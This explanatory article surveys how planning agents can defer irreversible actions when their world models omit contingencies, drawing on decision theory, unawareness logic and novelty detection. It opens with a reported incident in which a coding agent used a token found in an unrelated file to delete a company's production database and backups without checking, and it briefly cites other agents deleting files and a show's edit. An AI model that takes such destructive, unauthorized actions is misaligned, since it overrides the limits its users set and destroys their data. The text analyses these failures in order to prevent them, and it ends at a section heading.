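# Agents that defer irreversible actions when their model of the world is incomplete

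## What it means to defer an irreversible action because the model is incomplete

An agent that plans needs a model of the world to predict which outcomes its actions can have and how likely each is. No such model covers everything. Most omissions do little harm because the agent sees a bad result and corrects it, but it cannot do this when the action is irreversible. One response is to defer the action because the model may lack something that matters, and to use the delay to look for what is missing or hand the choice to someone else. Work on the problem comes from decision theory, the study of unawareness, and reinforcement learning. Since companies began to give language models access to live software, incidents in ordinary business have also informed it.

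### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software car-rental firms use to manage bookings and customer records. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the public account of PocketOS's founder, Jeremy Crane, quoted in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), the agent was working on a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from the cloud host Railway.

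To do so, the agent searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and, according to Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’*, did not know that it could also delete storage. A single request deleted the production database in about nine seconds. It also deleted the backups, because Railway kept them on the same volume.

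Crane then asked the agent why it had done this. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether other environments shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation (Business Today, *It took 9 seconds*, 2026). This reply is generated text, not a record of the agent's reasoning. A language model produces an explanation in a separate, later computation that starts from the answer already given, and *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees this computation uses whatever drove the decision. Fluency is not evidence of reliability either. Among the six frontier models in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the one that named the bias behind its errors most fluently was also the one most subject to it.

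Self-explanations have some value. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could edit an input to change their own prediction, and found that success rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The guess about staging may well be correct, but the reply by itself is not evidence of it, whereas the request to Railway and its effects are on record.

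Accounts also differ on how much data PocketOS got back. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* describes a partial backup with significant gaps, and Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover the past few months of data. But Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer was back "with all their data", and that Railway keeps off-site disaster backups whatever the customer has configured. Leib reports that Crane and Railway both confirmed the restoration, which took 30 minutes once Crane was in contact with Railway's chief executive. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) also reports that the data was restored "apparently in full". The fuller recovery is better supported, because Crane confirmed it himself despite having every reason to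 complain of missing records, and the bleaker accounts match the situation he had described before Railway stepped in.

The recovery was luck, so it does not justify the choice. For more than 30 hours, Crane did not know whether Railway could restore anything, and his customers spent a Saturday handing out cars without booking records. Later headlines describe similar cases, in which one coding agent deleted 48,000 files (Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*) and another wiped the finished season of a television show (Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*).

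### Terms

An agent's *world model* is whatever it uses to predict the possible outcomes of its actions and how likely each is. A *contingency* is a way the world might be that would change which action is best, such as a volume used in staging also holding production data. A world model is *incomplete* if it leaves out a contingency, action or outcome that matters to the choice. Leaving out irrelevant facts, such as the colour of Railway's server racks when the agent is deciding whether to delete a volume, does not make the model incomplete.

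A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks its next action, given what it has observed so far. A policy can be useful even when the agent's world model is poor. An agent that follows the policy "ask before deleting anything" may have hardly any model of what deletion does, but the policy will still protect it from some gaps that nobody has identified. In a system like Claude Opus 4.6, "world model" means the predictions its choices depend on, wherever they are in the network, since nobody wrote a table of states and probabilities into it.

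An action is *irreversible* if taking it makes some earlier situation impossible or prohibitively difficult to restore. Two actions with the same name can differ in whether they are reversible. Abdelwahab explains that, until the week of the incident, a user who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion through the programming interface took effect immediately and could not be undone.

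*Deferral* means holding back an action so that the agent can decide later or someone else can decide. It differs from refusal, which closes the question. *Review* is a bounded period of search, testing or consultation meant to find missing contingencies before the agent acts. An agent can defer without review, but it then returns to the choice with the same model and will probably choose the same way. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) combines the two in what it calls informed abstention, a pause that keeps the task open, blocks the agent's next operation, names what is missing, and leads to a question for the user, a limited check or a handoff.

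A *self-model* is the agent's representation of its own knowledge, abilities, learning or future choices. For example, "This volume holds test data" is part of the world model, while "I have not read how deletion works on this platform" is part of the self-model, as is the agent's estimate of whether reading about it would change the decision.

### A volume that may be safe to delete

Suppose an agent can delete a storage volume. Its model has two states: the volume is unused, with probability 0.99, or a test system is using it, with probability 0.01. Deleting the volume has a utility of 10 if it is unused and −50 if it is in use. Keeping it has a utility of 0. The agent can also inspect the volume first, which reduces utility by 1 and reveals which of the two states holds. It then deletes the volume if it is unused and keeps it if it is in use.

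| Choice | Unused (0.99) | In use by a test system (0.01) | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Delete now | 10 | −50 | 9.4 |
| Inspect, then choose | 9 | −1 | 8.9 |
| Keep | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of deleting now is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 50 = 9.4, and the expected value of inspecting first is 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 − 1 = 8.9. The agent deletes without inspecting because inspection avoids an expected loss of 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 but reduces the payoff by 1.

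This is correct given the model, but the model omits a third state, in which the volume holds the only live backups. The two probabilities already sum to one, and the table has no column for losing the backups, so repeating the calculation will always return 9.4 and 8.9. The agent can calculate the break-even probability, above which inspection is worthwhile, only once its model allows for the omitted state.

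### Uncertain odds, missing contingencies and failures of realizability

People use "the agent did not know" to describe quite different situations. In the mildest, the agent's model includes the contingency, but the agent is unsure of its probability. For instance, it may doubt the figure of 0.01 for a test system. That doubt can matter a lot (at 0.03, inspecting beats deleting by 8.7 to 8.2), but ordinary planning can handle it because the agent knows what it is uncertain about. It can gather data on that question, or try a range of probabilities and see whether the best action changes.

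When a contingency is missing from the model, the agent has no representation of it at all, a condition known as *unawareness*. Here, the missing contingency is that the volume holds live backups. Unawareness differs from assigning a probability of zero, which would require the agent to have considered the possibility, and the formal theory of unawareness exists largely to distinguish the two. The difference matters in practice because the inspection only separates "unused" from "in use by a test system". The model contains no prediction of what the inspection would show if neither were true, and a backup volume with no test system attached might well come back as unused. More data from a check built around the old states can therefore strengthen the wrong belief. The agent first needs a reason to look for a new state, and then needs to add that state to its model.

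An agent's model can also be incomplete because the true world lies outside every hypothesis the agent considers. *Realizability* is the assumption that this does not happen. In the Bayesian form given in *Embedded Agency* (2019), the environment that generates the agent's observations must have nonzero probability in the agent's prior, its distribution over possible worlds before it sees any evidence. Without realizability, an agent can still have a guaranteed bound on its total prediction loss, but the existing results that certify its actions as optimal require the assumption. So even if an agent has predicted well, that does not guarantee that its choice to delete something is optimal.

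An agent's model can be incomplete, in that it omits a contingency relevant to a choice, even when realizability holds, meaning that the actual world is among the agent's hypotheses. In the volume example, the model is incomplete whether or not the volume holds live backups, because it omits that possibility and the possibility bears on the choice. If the volume really is unused, the agent's hypotheses included the truth and the deletion does no damage. The actual world falls outside the model only if the volume holds the backups. Realizability can also fail without leaving out anything relevant to the choice. An agent may have no exactly true hypothesis about how Railway's storage works and still lack nothing that would change its decision.

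There is reason to expect realizability to fail for any agent that is part of the world it models. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes an agent that runs inside its environment, so the environment necessarily has more capacity than the agent. A wide set of hypotheses doesn't solve the problem. AIXI is a theoretical reinforcement-learning agent that weighs a very large class of possible environments. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a variant that must predict its own actions along with its observations. AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything in its hypothesis class, so the joint history of actions and observations comes from a process outside that class.

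An agent cannot always find out from data whether its model is incomplete. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019) proves this with a learner whose only hypothesis is that every input has the value one half. In one world the labels are fair coin flips, and the hypothesis is the best possible predictor. In the others a fixed function, itself drawn at random, sets the labels, and the hypothesis is wrong by a wide margin. If there are enough possible inputs, a sample will rarely contain the same one twice, so the labels look like coin flips in both cases and no algorithm can tell the cases apart much better than by guessing. The result rules out a general test that an agent could run once and then trust, though particular failures often do leave traces in the data.

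Outside observers cannot tell whether Cursor's agent underestimated the chance that the volume served production or whether its model did not include that possibility at all. Either would have produced the same request to Railway, and the later explanation does not settle the question.

### The steps of deferral

Deferral on these grounds runs through six steps.

1. Notice a possible gap. The agent needs some sign that its model lacks something, such as an unexpected observation or an assumption that it never checked. The credential mismatch was an occasion of this sort. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian use the term *verification gap* for the moment when an agent is about to act on a guess about the current state that it has not confirmed.

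2. Judge whether anyone can undo the action. If undoing is cheap, the agent can often act and watch what happens. Here the answer was in print. When another Railway customer asked about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee replied, in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent, and quoted the sentence of the documentation that gave the warning.

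3. Compare waiting with acting. Delay has a price: the task stalls, and in some settings the situation gets worse in the meantime. A credential mismatch in staging does not look like an emergency.

4. Review. The agent looks for what it has left out, within a limit fixed beforehand. It could have read the documentation, looked up which environments used the volume, or asked Crane. For a verification gap, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian recommend one clear check, after which the agent either proceeds or hands the matter over.

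5. Revise the model. In the volume example this means a third column, with a probability and payoffs of its own. Finding nothing is also a result, though it shows only that this search, with these tools, turned up nothing.

6. Decide. The agent deletes, keeps the volume or leaves the choice to someone else. It may also defer again, if the review has raised a question worth another round.

The later steps all depend on the first, because an agent that notices no gap in its model has no reason to ask whether an action can be undone, and the values of 9.4 and 8.9 favor going ahead. The pause that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose partly avoids this problem by tying the trigger to the requirements of the operation. The agent stops, whether or not it feels unsure, if a required field is empty, it cannot confirm some state, or nobody has authorized the particular step. However, the trigger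 covers only preconditions that somebody thought to specify. They also argue that agents learn to skip the pause because of how they are currently scored. In the database tasks of the AgentBench benchmark, which are graded on the final state of a table, an agent that correctly guesses a record's identifier earns the same score as one that checked it.

A designer could instead require a review before every irreversible action, whether or not the agent has noticed a problem. Cursor's agent seems to have had a rule of roughly this kind. Its reply to Crane quotes an instruction never to run destructive or irreversible commands in git, the tool programmers use to track versions of their code, unless the user explicitly asks for them. If the quotation is accurate, the rule did not cover deleting a volume at Railway, which is not a git command. In any case, it did not prevent the deletion. Railway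 has since built a delay into its own system, so a deletion through the programming interface now takes 48 hours to become final, regardless of what the agent notices.

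## How an agent can represent what its model leaves out

To defer, an agent must first notice a gap in its world model, but the usual kind of model cannot represent gaps. Decision theory describes uncertainty with a *state space*, a list of mutually exclusive states, exactly one of which is true, like the two states in the table for the storage volume.

The economists Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that an agent described by a standard state space cannot be unaware of anything. Adding columns to the table, including a spare one for what the model leaves out, does not change this.

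### The impossibility result

Let Ω be the set of all states. An *event* is a set of states, such as all those in which the volume holds live backups. In each state the agent regards certain states as possible, and it knows an event E if E holds in all of them. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows E, U(E) is the set in which it is unaware of E, and ¬ means "not". Dekel and colleagues require only that U meet three conditions.

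- *Plausibility*: an agent that is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that it does not know E.
- *KU introspection*: an agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event E. It may know that it is missing something, but if it could say what, it would no longer be missing it.
- *AU introspection*: an agent that is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of E.

Ordinary models add a fourth assumption, *necessitation*, on which the agent knows whatever is true in every state, so K(Ω) = Ω. The four together rule out unawareness:

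1. Suppose the agent is unaware of E. By AU introspection, it is unaware of the event U(E).
2. Plausibility, applied to U(E), then implies that the agent does not know that it does not know U(E).
3. By KU introspection, the agent knows U(E) in no state at all. "The agent does not know U(E)" is therefore true in every state, which makes it the event Ω.
4. Put into step 2, this means that the agent does not know Ω.
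5. By necessitation the agent always knows Ω. So there is no state in which it is unaware of E.

In symbols, U(E) ⊆ UU(E) ⊆ ¬K¬KU(E) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

Necessitation conflicts with unawareness when, for example, an agent has never thought about whether the volume holds live backups. The sentence "the agent does not know that it is unaware of the backups" is true in every state, so by necessitation the agent knows it. But an agent that has never thought of backups cannot know a sentence about them.

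Dropping necessitation does not help much. Most models also assume monotonicity, meaning that if E implies F, an agent that knows E also knows F. If a model keeps monotonicity but drops necessitation, an agent that is unaware of one event knows nothing. Dekel and colleagues found a three-state example that drops both assumptions and satisfies the three conditions. But they showed that it violates the mild requirement that an agent aware of a proposition should know obvious truths about it, such as "if the volume holds backups, it holds backups". Adding that requirement back means that an agent that is unaware of one event is unaware of every event.

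Earlier economists had hoped to model unawareness by letting the agent fail to know its own ignorance. In one of their examples, Sherlock Holmes notices one night that no dog barked and no cat howled. A human intruder would have made the dog bark and a dog would have made the cat howl, so Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson draws no conclusion from the silence and still considers all three states possible: a human intruder, a dog, or nobody. He does not know that there was a human intruder, and he does not know that he does not know it, which looks like unawareness. But if unawareness means having no knowledge of an event at any level, Watson is aware of the event "Watson is unaware of the human intruder", which violates AU introspection.

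Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the use of a state in these models as both the modeler's full description of a way the world might be and the agent's own description. If the agent has missed something, its description should leave that out.

Some papers dispute the general conclusion that a standard state space cannot represent unawareness. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) separates three notions of awareness and argues that a standard state space may be inadequate for one of them but can represent the other two. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, argues that necessitation, which requires an agent to know whatever is true in every state, is unfair to an unaware agent. Rathke's revised version allows unawareness in a standard space, but the agent no longer knows everything that is true throughout that space. Some such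 limit is hard to avoid for an agent that has no representation of a contingency at all.

### Several state spaces of differing richness

The best-known way to impose the limit is to use more than one state space. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) orders state spaces by how much each can express and connects them with *projections*, which turn a richer description into a poorer one by removing whatever the poorer vocabulary can't express.

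Two yes-or-no questions about the volume, whether a test system uses it and whether it holds live backups, give four state spaces. The richest has four states, one for each combination of answers. Below it are two spaces with two states each, one space for each question, and at the bottom is a space with a single state that answers neither. Suppose the true state, in the richest space, is that no test system uses the volume and it holds live backups. The agent's possibilities lie in the space that has only the test-system question. Projecting the true state onto that space keeps "no test system uses it" and erases the fact that the volume holds live backups.

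In this structure, the event "the volume holds live backups" and its negation contain only states from spaces that can express whether the volume holds live backups. A state that specifies only that no test system uses the volume belongs to neither. If the agent considers only states like this possible, it is unaware of both the event and its negation.

With these definitions, the last step of the impossibility proof fails. The agent still never knows U(E), but the event "the agent does not know U(E)" now covers only the states whose vocabulary can express E, rather than all states. An agent knows this smaller event only if it is aware of E. The chain of inclusions therefore ends at U(E) ⊆ U(E), which is not a contradiction.

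Unawareness also affects an agent's choices in a way that differs from assigning zero probability. Decision theorists call an event *null* for an agent if changing the payoffs in that event never changes what the agent prefers. If an agent has considered whether there are backups and is certain there are none, "there are backups" is null for it, but "there are no backups" is not. *Preference-Based Unawareness* (Schipper, 2011) shows that when an agent is unaware of an event, both the event and its negation are null.

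A language-model agent can discuss backups well when somebody mentions them and still choose an action using predictions that leave them out. It is then unaware of backups in the same sense that Dekel and colleagues describe a doctor of an earlier generation as unaware of AIDS. They mean that she did not foresee such a disease, whether or not she could have answered a question about it. Asking "does anything else live on this volume?" may be enough to make the agent aware of the backups.

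However, only the modeler sees the whole arrangement of spaces; the agent sees one of the poorer spaces and has no sign that a richer one exists. The agent cannot even express "I am unaware of something" as a list of alternatives ("I am unaware of E, or of F, or of G"), because Heifetz and colleagues define "or" so that such a list needs a vocabulary at least as rich as all its members together, and an agent with that vocabulary would have nothing left to be unaware of. To act on the incompleteness of its model, the agent needs a rule for adding a state once it encounters one and a placeholder for states it has not yet encountered.

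### Adding a state to the model

In ordinary Bayesian updating, an agent learns that some states are false, sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the rest. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) proposes the reverse for when an agent discovers a state its model left out. The agent assigns the new state some probability and scales down the old states proportionally, so the ratios among them stay fixed.

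In the volume example, "unused" had probability 0.99 and "in use by a test system" had 0.01. Suppose the agent learns that volumes on this platform sometimes hold the only live backups, gives that state a probability of 0.02, and sets the loss from deleting the backups at 1,000. The two old states share the remaining 0.98 in the same 99 to 1 ratio. The agent also finds an inspection that can tell all three states apart and, as before, carries a loss of 1.

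| Choice | Unused (0.9702) | Test system (0.0098) | Live backups (0.02) | Expected value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Delete now | 10 | −50 | −1,000 | −10.8 |
| Inspect, then choose | 9 | −1 | −1 | 8.7 |
| Keep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The expected value of deleting falls from 9.4 to −10.8. The agent can now also calculate that inspecting is better than deleting when the probability of live backups exceeds about 0.0005, or one in 2,000. The rule fixes only how the old states divide the remaining probability, so the agent has to get the new state's probability, here 0.02, from another source.

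It also matters where a new state comes from. Karni and Vierø build states out of acts and consequences, so that each state specifies which consequence each available act would have. Two acts and two consequences give four states. A new consequence adds states, whereas a new act splits every existing state into finer ones, because each must now specify what the new act would do. *Do You Know What I Mean?* (Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin, 2026) similarly separates *restricted* awareness, which misses whole states, from *coarse* awareness, which misses distinctions between states. If "unused" meant that nobody needed the contents, the backups are a new state, as in the table. If it only meant that no running system was attached, "unused" already included backup volumes, and the 0.02 should come entirely out of the 0.99. The choice makes little difference for deletion, which comes to about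 −10.8 either way.

An agent may also discover that an act it already knew about can lead to a consequence it already knew about. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, which gave the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever a place to breed. Karni and Vierø treat this as the discovery of a new link, where something that had zero probability becomes possible, and they shift probability to it by the same proportional rule. The PocketOS deletion looks similar. Deleting a volume and losing the backups were both familiar ideas, and the link between them was in Railway's documentation.

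The rule fails when the discovery changes how strongly the old evidence favors one old state over another. Suppose the agent gave "unused" 0.99 and "used by a test system" 0.01 because it had seen no system attached to the volume all week. It then realizes that backup jobs attach a volume only for the few minutes they run each night. The agent adds the backup state, but it also realizes that test jobs can run the same way. A week with no attachments seen is now much weaker evidence against a test system, so a sensible agent might move to 0.90 for unused, 0.08 for a test system and 0.02 for backups. The ratio of unused to test system has dropped from 99:1 to about 11:1.

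The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson made this kind of objection in 2021, arguing that a new possibility can affect how the old ones compare, so rationality does not always require keeping their ratios fixed. A defender of the rule can reply that the agent in the example first became aware of a new state, which called for proportional rescaling, and then learned something about short jobs, which called for ordinary updating. This reply works when the two steps can be separated, but here the agent received no new observation about the volume, and thinking of the new state made it reconsider the old ones. Proportional rescaling is best treated as a default for discoveries that don't affect how the existing possibilities compare, and an agent that has just been surprised should check whether its discovery is of that kind before relying on the rule.

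### A placeholder for the unknown

The agent can prepare for a missing state before it knows what the state is. The simplest device is a *catch-all hypothesis*, a column labeled "something else". *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014; a draft of work published in 2017) formalizes this by adding a consequence that means "none of the above". With two acts and two known consequences, the addition raises the number of states from four to nine. Four of these are fully describable, and the other five assign the unknown consequence to at least one act. This agent believes that its model is incomplete but cannot say what is missing, which KU introspection permits.

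Karni and Vierø want the agent's choices to reveal its beliefs, so every bet must be one that somebody could settle afterwards. A bet on "none of the above" can be settled because people can recognize an unlisted result once it has happened. If a third consequence is discovered, it gets its own name and no longer counts as "none of the above". The table then grows to sixteen states, nine of which can be fully described.

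An agent's sense of ignorance need not shrink as it makes discoveries. As explorers found unknown regions of the Earth, fewer were left to find, but the discovery of the structure of DNA raised questions that nobody had known to ask. In Karni and Vierø's model, the probability that an agent assigns to further discoveries can fall, rise or stay the same after each discovery.

The agent also has to assign a utility to a consequence that it cannot describe. Karni and Vierø interpret a high value as excitement about the unknown and a low one as fear. In the volume example, if the agent gives "none of the above" a probability of 0.02, deleting now has an expected utility of 0.98 × 9.4 + 0.02u, where u is the utility of the unknown consequence. This is higher than the expected utility of keeping the volume unless u is below about −460. An agent can therefore allow for an unknown consequence, calculate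 correctly, and still delete the volume.

Grant and Quiggin argued in 2013 that induction from experience justifies reserving some probability for the unknown. An agent that has repeatedly become aware of things it had missed should infer that there are probably more. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, finds this argument compelling. To apply it, an agent needs a record of past surprises and a judgment about which of them resemble the present case. Ten surprises on a familiar platform are weak evidence about a new one, though they give little reason to expect fewer surprises there. An agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones has no such record unless its designers supply it.

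### Can evidence test "something else"?

Bayesian updating requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, but a catch-all hypothesis ("something else is true") doesn't specify one.

Suppose the agent runs an inspection and gets a message it has never seen, "volume locked". The message has a probability of 0.001 under each of the two named states, and the catch-all state, "something else", starts with a probability of 0.02. The probability of "something else" rises to about 0.95 if the unknown state would always produce this message, and falls to zero if it never would. The agent has no idea what the unknown state is, so it cannot choose between these answers. It can still compare the named states with each other, because the ratio of their probabilities doesn't depend on the catch-all, but that doesn't help it decide whether to trust the list as a whole.

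One response is to accept that the placeholder does not behave like an ordinary event. In the framework of Guerdjikova and colleagues, two agents with different vocabularies try to translate each other's statements. One assumes that oil prices cannot be negative, and the other does not. When the second says that the price is below 200 yuan, no statement in the first agent's language covers everything this allows, because it includes negative prices. The framework translates such statements as a special element, written \*, which includes everything the agent can express and possibly more. The agent cannot divide \*, and \* may have no negation. This represents an unknown more accurately than an extra column does, but it gives a planner less to calculate with.

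Schipper has a more practical answer, which is to predict that something new will happen without predicting what. An agent that draws objects one after another can ask whether the next will be of a kind it has seen before. Biologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species they have yet to find. Suppose that after T draws the agent has met k kinds. In a rule that Schipper takes from this statistical literature,

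probability that the next object is new = (αk + θ) / (T + θ),

and a known kind that has turned up n times has probability (n − α) / (T + θ) of turning up again. The parameter θ reflects how strongly the agent expected novelty at the outset, and α reflects how far past novelties lead it to expect more.

Suppose the agent has examined 100 volumes and found four kinds of use. With θ = 1 and α = 0, the probability that the next volume has a new kind of use is 1/101, or about 1%. With θ = 1 and α = 0.5, it is 3/101, or about 3%. With those same parameters, it would be 7/101, or about 7%, if the agent had found twelve kinds of use in the 100 volumes. If the agent expects a new kind once in a hundred volumes but finds one in every ten, that is evidence against its parameters. The rule thus uses past surprises to calculate the probability of another, and it could supply the 0.02 that reverse Bayesianism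 does not determine.

This partly answers the objection, because evidence can now test how often the agent should expect novelty, though not whether this particular volume is the novel one. The rule also assumes that the agent samples in roughly the same way each time, so it transfers poorly to a new platform. And it counts only the novelties that the agent recognizes. If the inspection reports every backup volume as "unused", the agent will record a hundred uneventful draws and its estimate will be too low.

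The rule keeps the ratios between the probabilities of known kinds fixed when a new kind appears, as Karni and Vierø's reverse Bayesianism requires. Schipper shows that beliefs that treat the order of the draws as irrelevant don't always keep these ratios fixed, and an older prediction rule due to Kuipers doesn't either. So an agent can coherently expect novelty without following reverse Bayesianism.

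### What a surprise is worth

These approaches let an agent believe that its model has a gap. Whether that belief makes the agent careful depends on what it expects to happen if it finds the gap. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) show this in *Unintended Consequences*, which studies an agent that is unsure which causal model of the world is correct. The agent assigns probabilities to several causal models, chooses an action, observes some of the effects and updates the probabilities.

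In the basic version, the agent never suspects that the truth lies outside the models it is considering. One example is a colonial governor in India who offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects the bounty to clear the snakes at a small cost, for a payoff of −1, compared with −2 if he does nothing. People start breeding cobras to collect the money, some escape, and the payoff is −5. The governor's model did not allow for an increase in snakes, so he adopts a different model and withdraws the bounty. The discovery refutes his old beliefs outright, so he does not keep them in rescaled form.

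In another example, an invented tribe prays before every dawn, convinced that the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun rises each day as predicted, and since the tribe never skips the prayer, it never sees evidence against the belief. Halpern and colleagues call this a *steady state*, in which the best action given the agent's beliefs produces only observations that don't change those beliefs.

To let the agent doubt its whole set of models, they add two quantities. The chance that action a produces an observation none of the agent's models can explain is ξ(a). The value that the agent expects from learning something unforeseeable is v\*. It is a best guess at how well things would go, now and later, if the agent had to throw out its current beliefs. The value of an action is then

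ξ(a) · v\* + (1 − ξ(a)) · (expected value under current beliefs).

The second term includes future payoffs, and the agent revises ξ after each observation. The agent cannot specify what a surprise would be, so v\* has to represent every possible surprise.

A higher chance of surprise therefore makes an action more attractive when v\* is above the action's value under current beliefs, and less attractive when v\* is below it. In the volume example, deleting now is worth 9.4 under current beliefs, inspecting first is worth 8.9 and keeping the volume is worth 0. If keeping the volume cannot surprise the agent and an uneventful inspection removes any remaining doubt about deletion, the best choice depends on v\* and on which action is more likely to bring a surprise.

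| Chance of surprise | v\* | Delete now | Inspect first | Best choice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Deleting 0.10, inspecting 0.02 | 50 | 13.5 | 9.7 | Delete now |
| Deleting 0.10, inspecting 0.02 | −100 | −1.5 | 6.7 | Inspect first |
| Deleting 0.02, inspecting 0.10 | 50 | 10.2 | 13.0 | Inspect first |
| Deleting 0.02, inspecting 0.10 | −100 | 7.2 | −2.0 | Delete now |

In the first row, the agent knows that deletion may do something it cannot foresee, and rates deletion higher for that reason. An optimistic v\* favors whichever action the agent understands least. Designers may set v\* high to make agents explore. This would help the praying tribe if its belief were false, since skipping a single prayer would reveal the error, but if the belief were true, the tribe would lose the sun.

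Pessimism about surprises doesn't by itself make an agent cautious. In the last row, the agent assigns surprises a low value, and it deletes without looking because a careful inspection is more likely than a quick deletion to reveal one. An accurate v\* doesn't guarantee restraint either. Suppose the governor had put the chance of a surprise from the bounty at one in five and its value at −5, which is what he later suffered. Over a single period, the bounty would have been worth 0.2 × (−5) + 0.8 × (−1) = −1.8, still better than the −2 of doing nothing.

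Halpern and colleagues point out that novelty is attractive only when the known options have low value. If v\* is 5 and deleting a volume is worth 9.4, the chance of a surprise counts against deletion. Now suppose the agent is stuck, and reporting failure is worth −2. An unfamiliar command is worth −3 under current beliefs but has a 0.2 chance of a surprise, so its expected value is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−3) = −1.4. This is better than −2, so the agent tries the command. With the same v\*, the agent is therefore cautious when work is going well and more willing to try the unknown when it is blocked. A credential mismatch was blocking Cursor's agent when it deleted PocketOS's volume, although there is no evidence that it weighed its options this way.

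The weakness for deferral is that v\* is the same for every action, so learning about the backups from Railway's documentation and learning about them by destroying them would both count as a surprise worth v\*. Giving each action its own v\* would separate them. If a surprise from deletion is worth −1,000 and one from inspection is worth 5, then with the chances in the last row, deleting now is worth −10.8 and inspecting first is worth 8.5. The agent gets the same figure for deletion as in the three-state table without being able to name the backups. It does need to know that a surprise from deletion would come too late to act on.

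## How an agent can notice that its model is incomplete

In the model of Halpern and colleagues, an agent needs to estimate the probability that an action will produce something none of its hypotheses can explain. Evidence for that estimate can come from failed predictions, disagreement among several learned models, how much the situation differs from familiar cases, preconditions the agent cannot confirm, and a record of past surprises.

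A sign that the agent's model is incomplete can prevent an irreversible mistake only if it appears before the irreversible action. Such a sign may come from an earlier, harmless action, as the credential mismatch at PocketOS did.

An agent cannot notice some gaps in its model. *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events* (Wray, Jones and Laird, 2025) describes situations outside an agent's *design scope*, the range of conditions its builders assumed. In the mildest, the features are familiar but their values are not, as when a self-driving car trained on ordinary roads has to go well above 100 mph. In others, the sensors pick up the relevant data but the agent has no feature for it, as when a lane-following system meets snow for the first time. In the worst, the sensors cannot register the difference, so a car that cannot tell lava from rock will plan its way around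 both identically. Similarly, an agent whose only check reports whether a system is attached to a volume has no way to detect backups.

### Failed predictions

The simplest measure of a failed prediction is the probability that the model gave to what the agent then observed. If every state in the model gave the observation the same probability, ordinary updating leaves the agent's beliefs unchanged, however low that probability was. After the "volume locked" message, for example, the two named states keep their 99 to 1 ratio and the agent carries on as before. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) notes more generally that agents who consider only one way their signals could arise never abandon it, even as evidence against it accumulates. The agent therefore needs a separate test of how well its model predicts overall.

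An observation can be improbable without showing that the agent's model is incomplete. For example, any particular random identifier for a volume is extremely improbable, but seeing one is no cause for alarm. Designers usually set a threshold for how much surprise counts as a warning. Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023) argue in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* that choosing this threshold requires some advance knowledge of the anomalies, so their method derives it from the world model itself.

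The agent in their main experiments uses DreamerV2, which compresses each camera image into an internal code called a *latent state*. At every step the model estimates this state once from the history alone and once from the history plus the new image. Write z for the latent state, h for the history, x for the image and h₀ for an empty history. KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The method reports a novelty when

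KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)] > KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀)] − KL[p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h₀,x)].

The left side is the surprise, meaning how far the new image moves the model's estimate. The right side is how much closer the model gets to its full estimate with the image alone than with no input. In a familiar environment, a trained model predicts well from history, so the left side is small. Something new raises the left side and can lower the right, because the model can no longer make sense of the image without the history. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested this on games and simulated robots, with changes such as lava appearing in a grid world or cars turning invisible in the Atari game *Freeway*.

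The test needs the image from each step, so it runs after the step. That can still be early enough if the new thing is visible from a distance. Lava that comes into view may trigger the alarm while the agent is several squares away, but a floor that looks ordinary and gives way will trigger it only once the agent is falling. Zollicoffer and colleagues note that a change in how the world works may take several actions to show. They also reject a drop in reward as a signal because the agent may be unable to recover by then.

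An agent that follows an explicit plan gets its predictions from the plan. *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011) describes software that compares events with those expected under a military plan. The difficulty is deciding which deviations matter. For example, if a squad should reach a certain place at 07:00, the mission determines how late or how far away it can be before the plan is in trouble. A monitor that reports every deviation soon overwhelms its users with alerts.

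All these tests miss a gap whose effects look the way the model predicted, as when the inspection reports a backup volume as "unused".

### An agent that learns of a state by entering it

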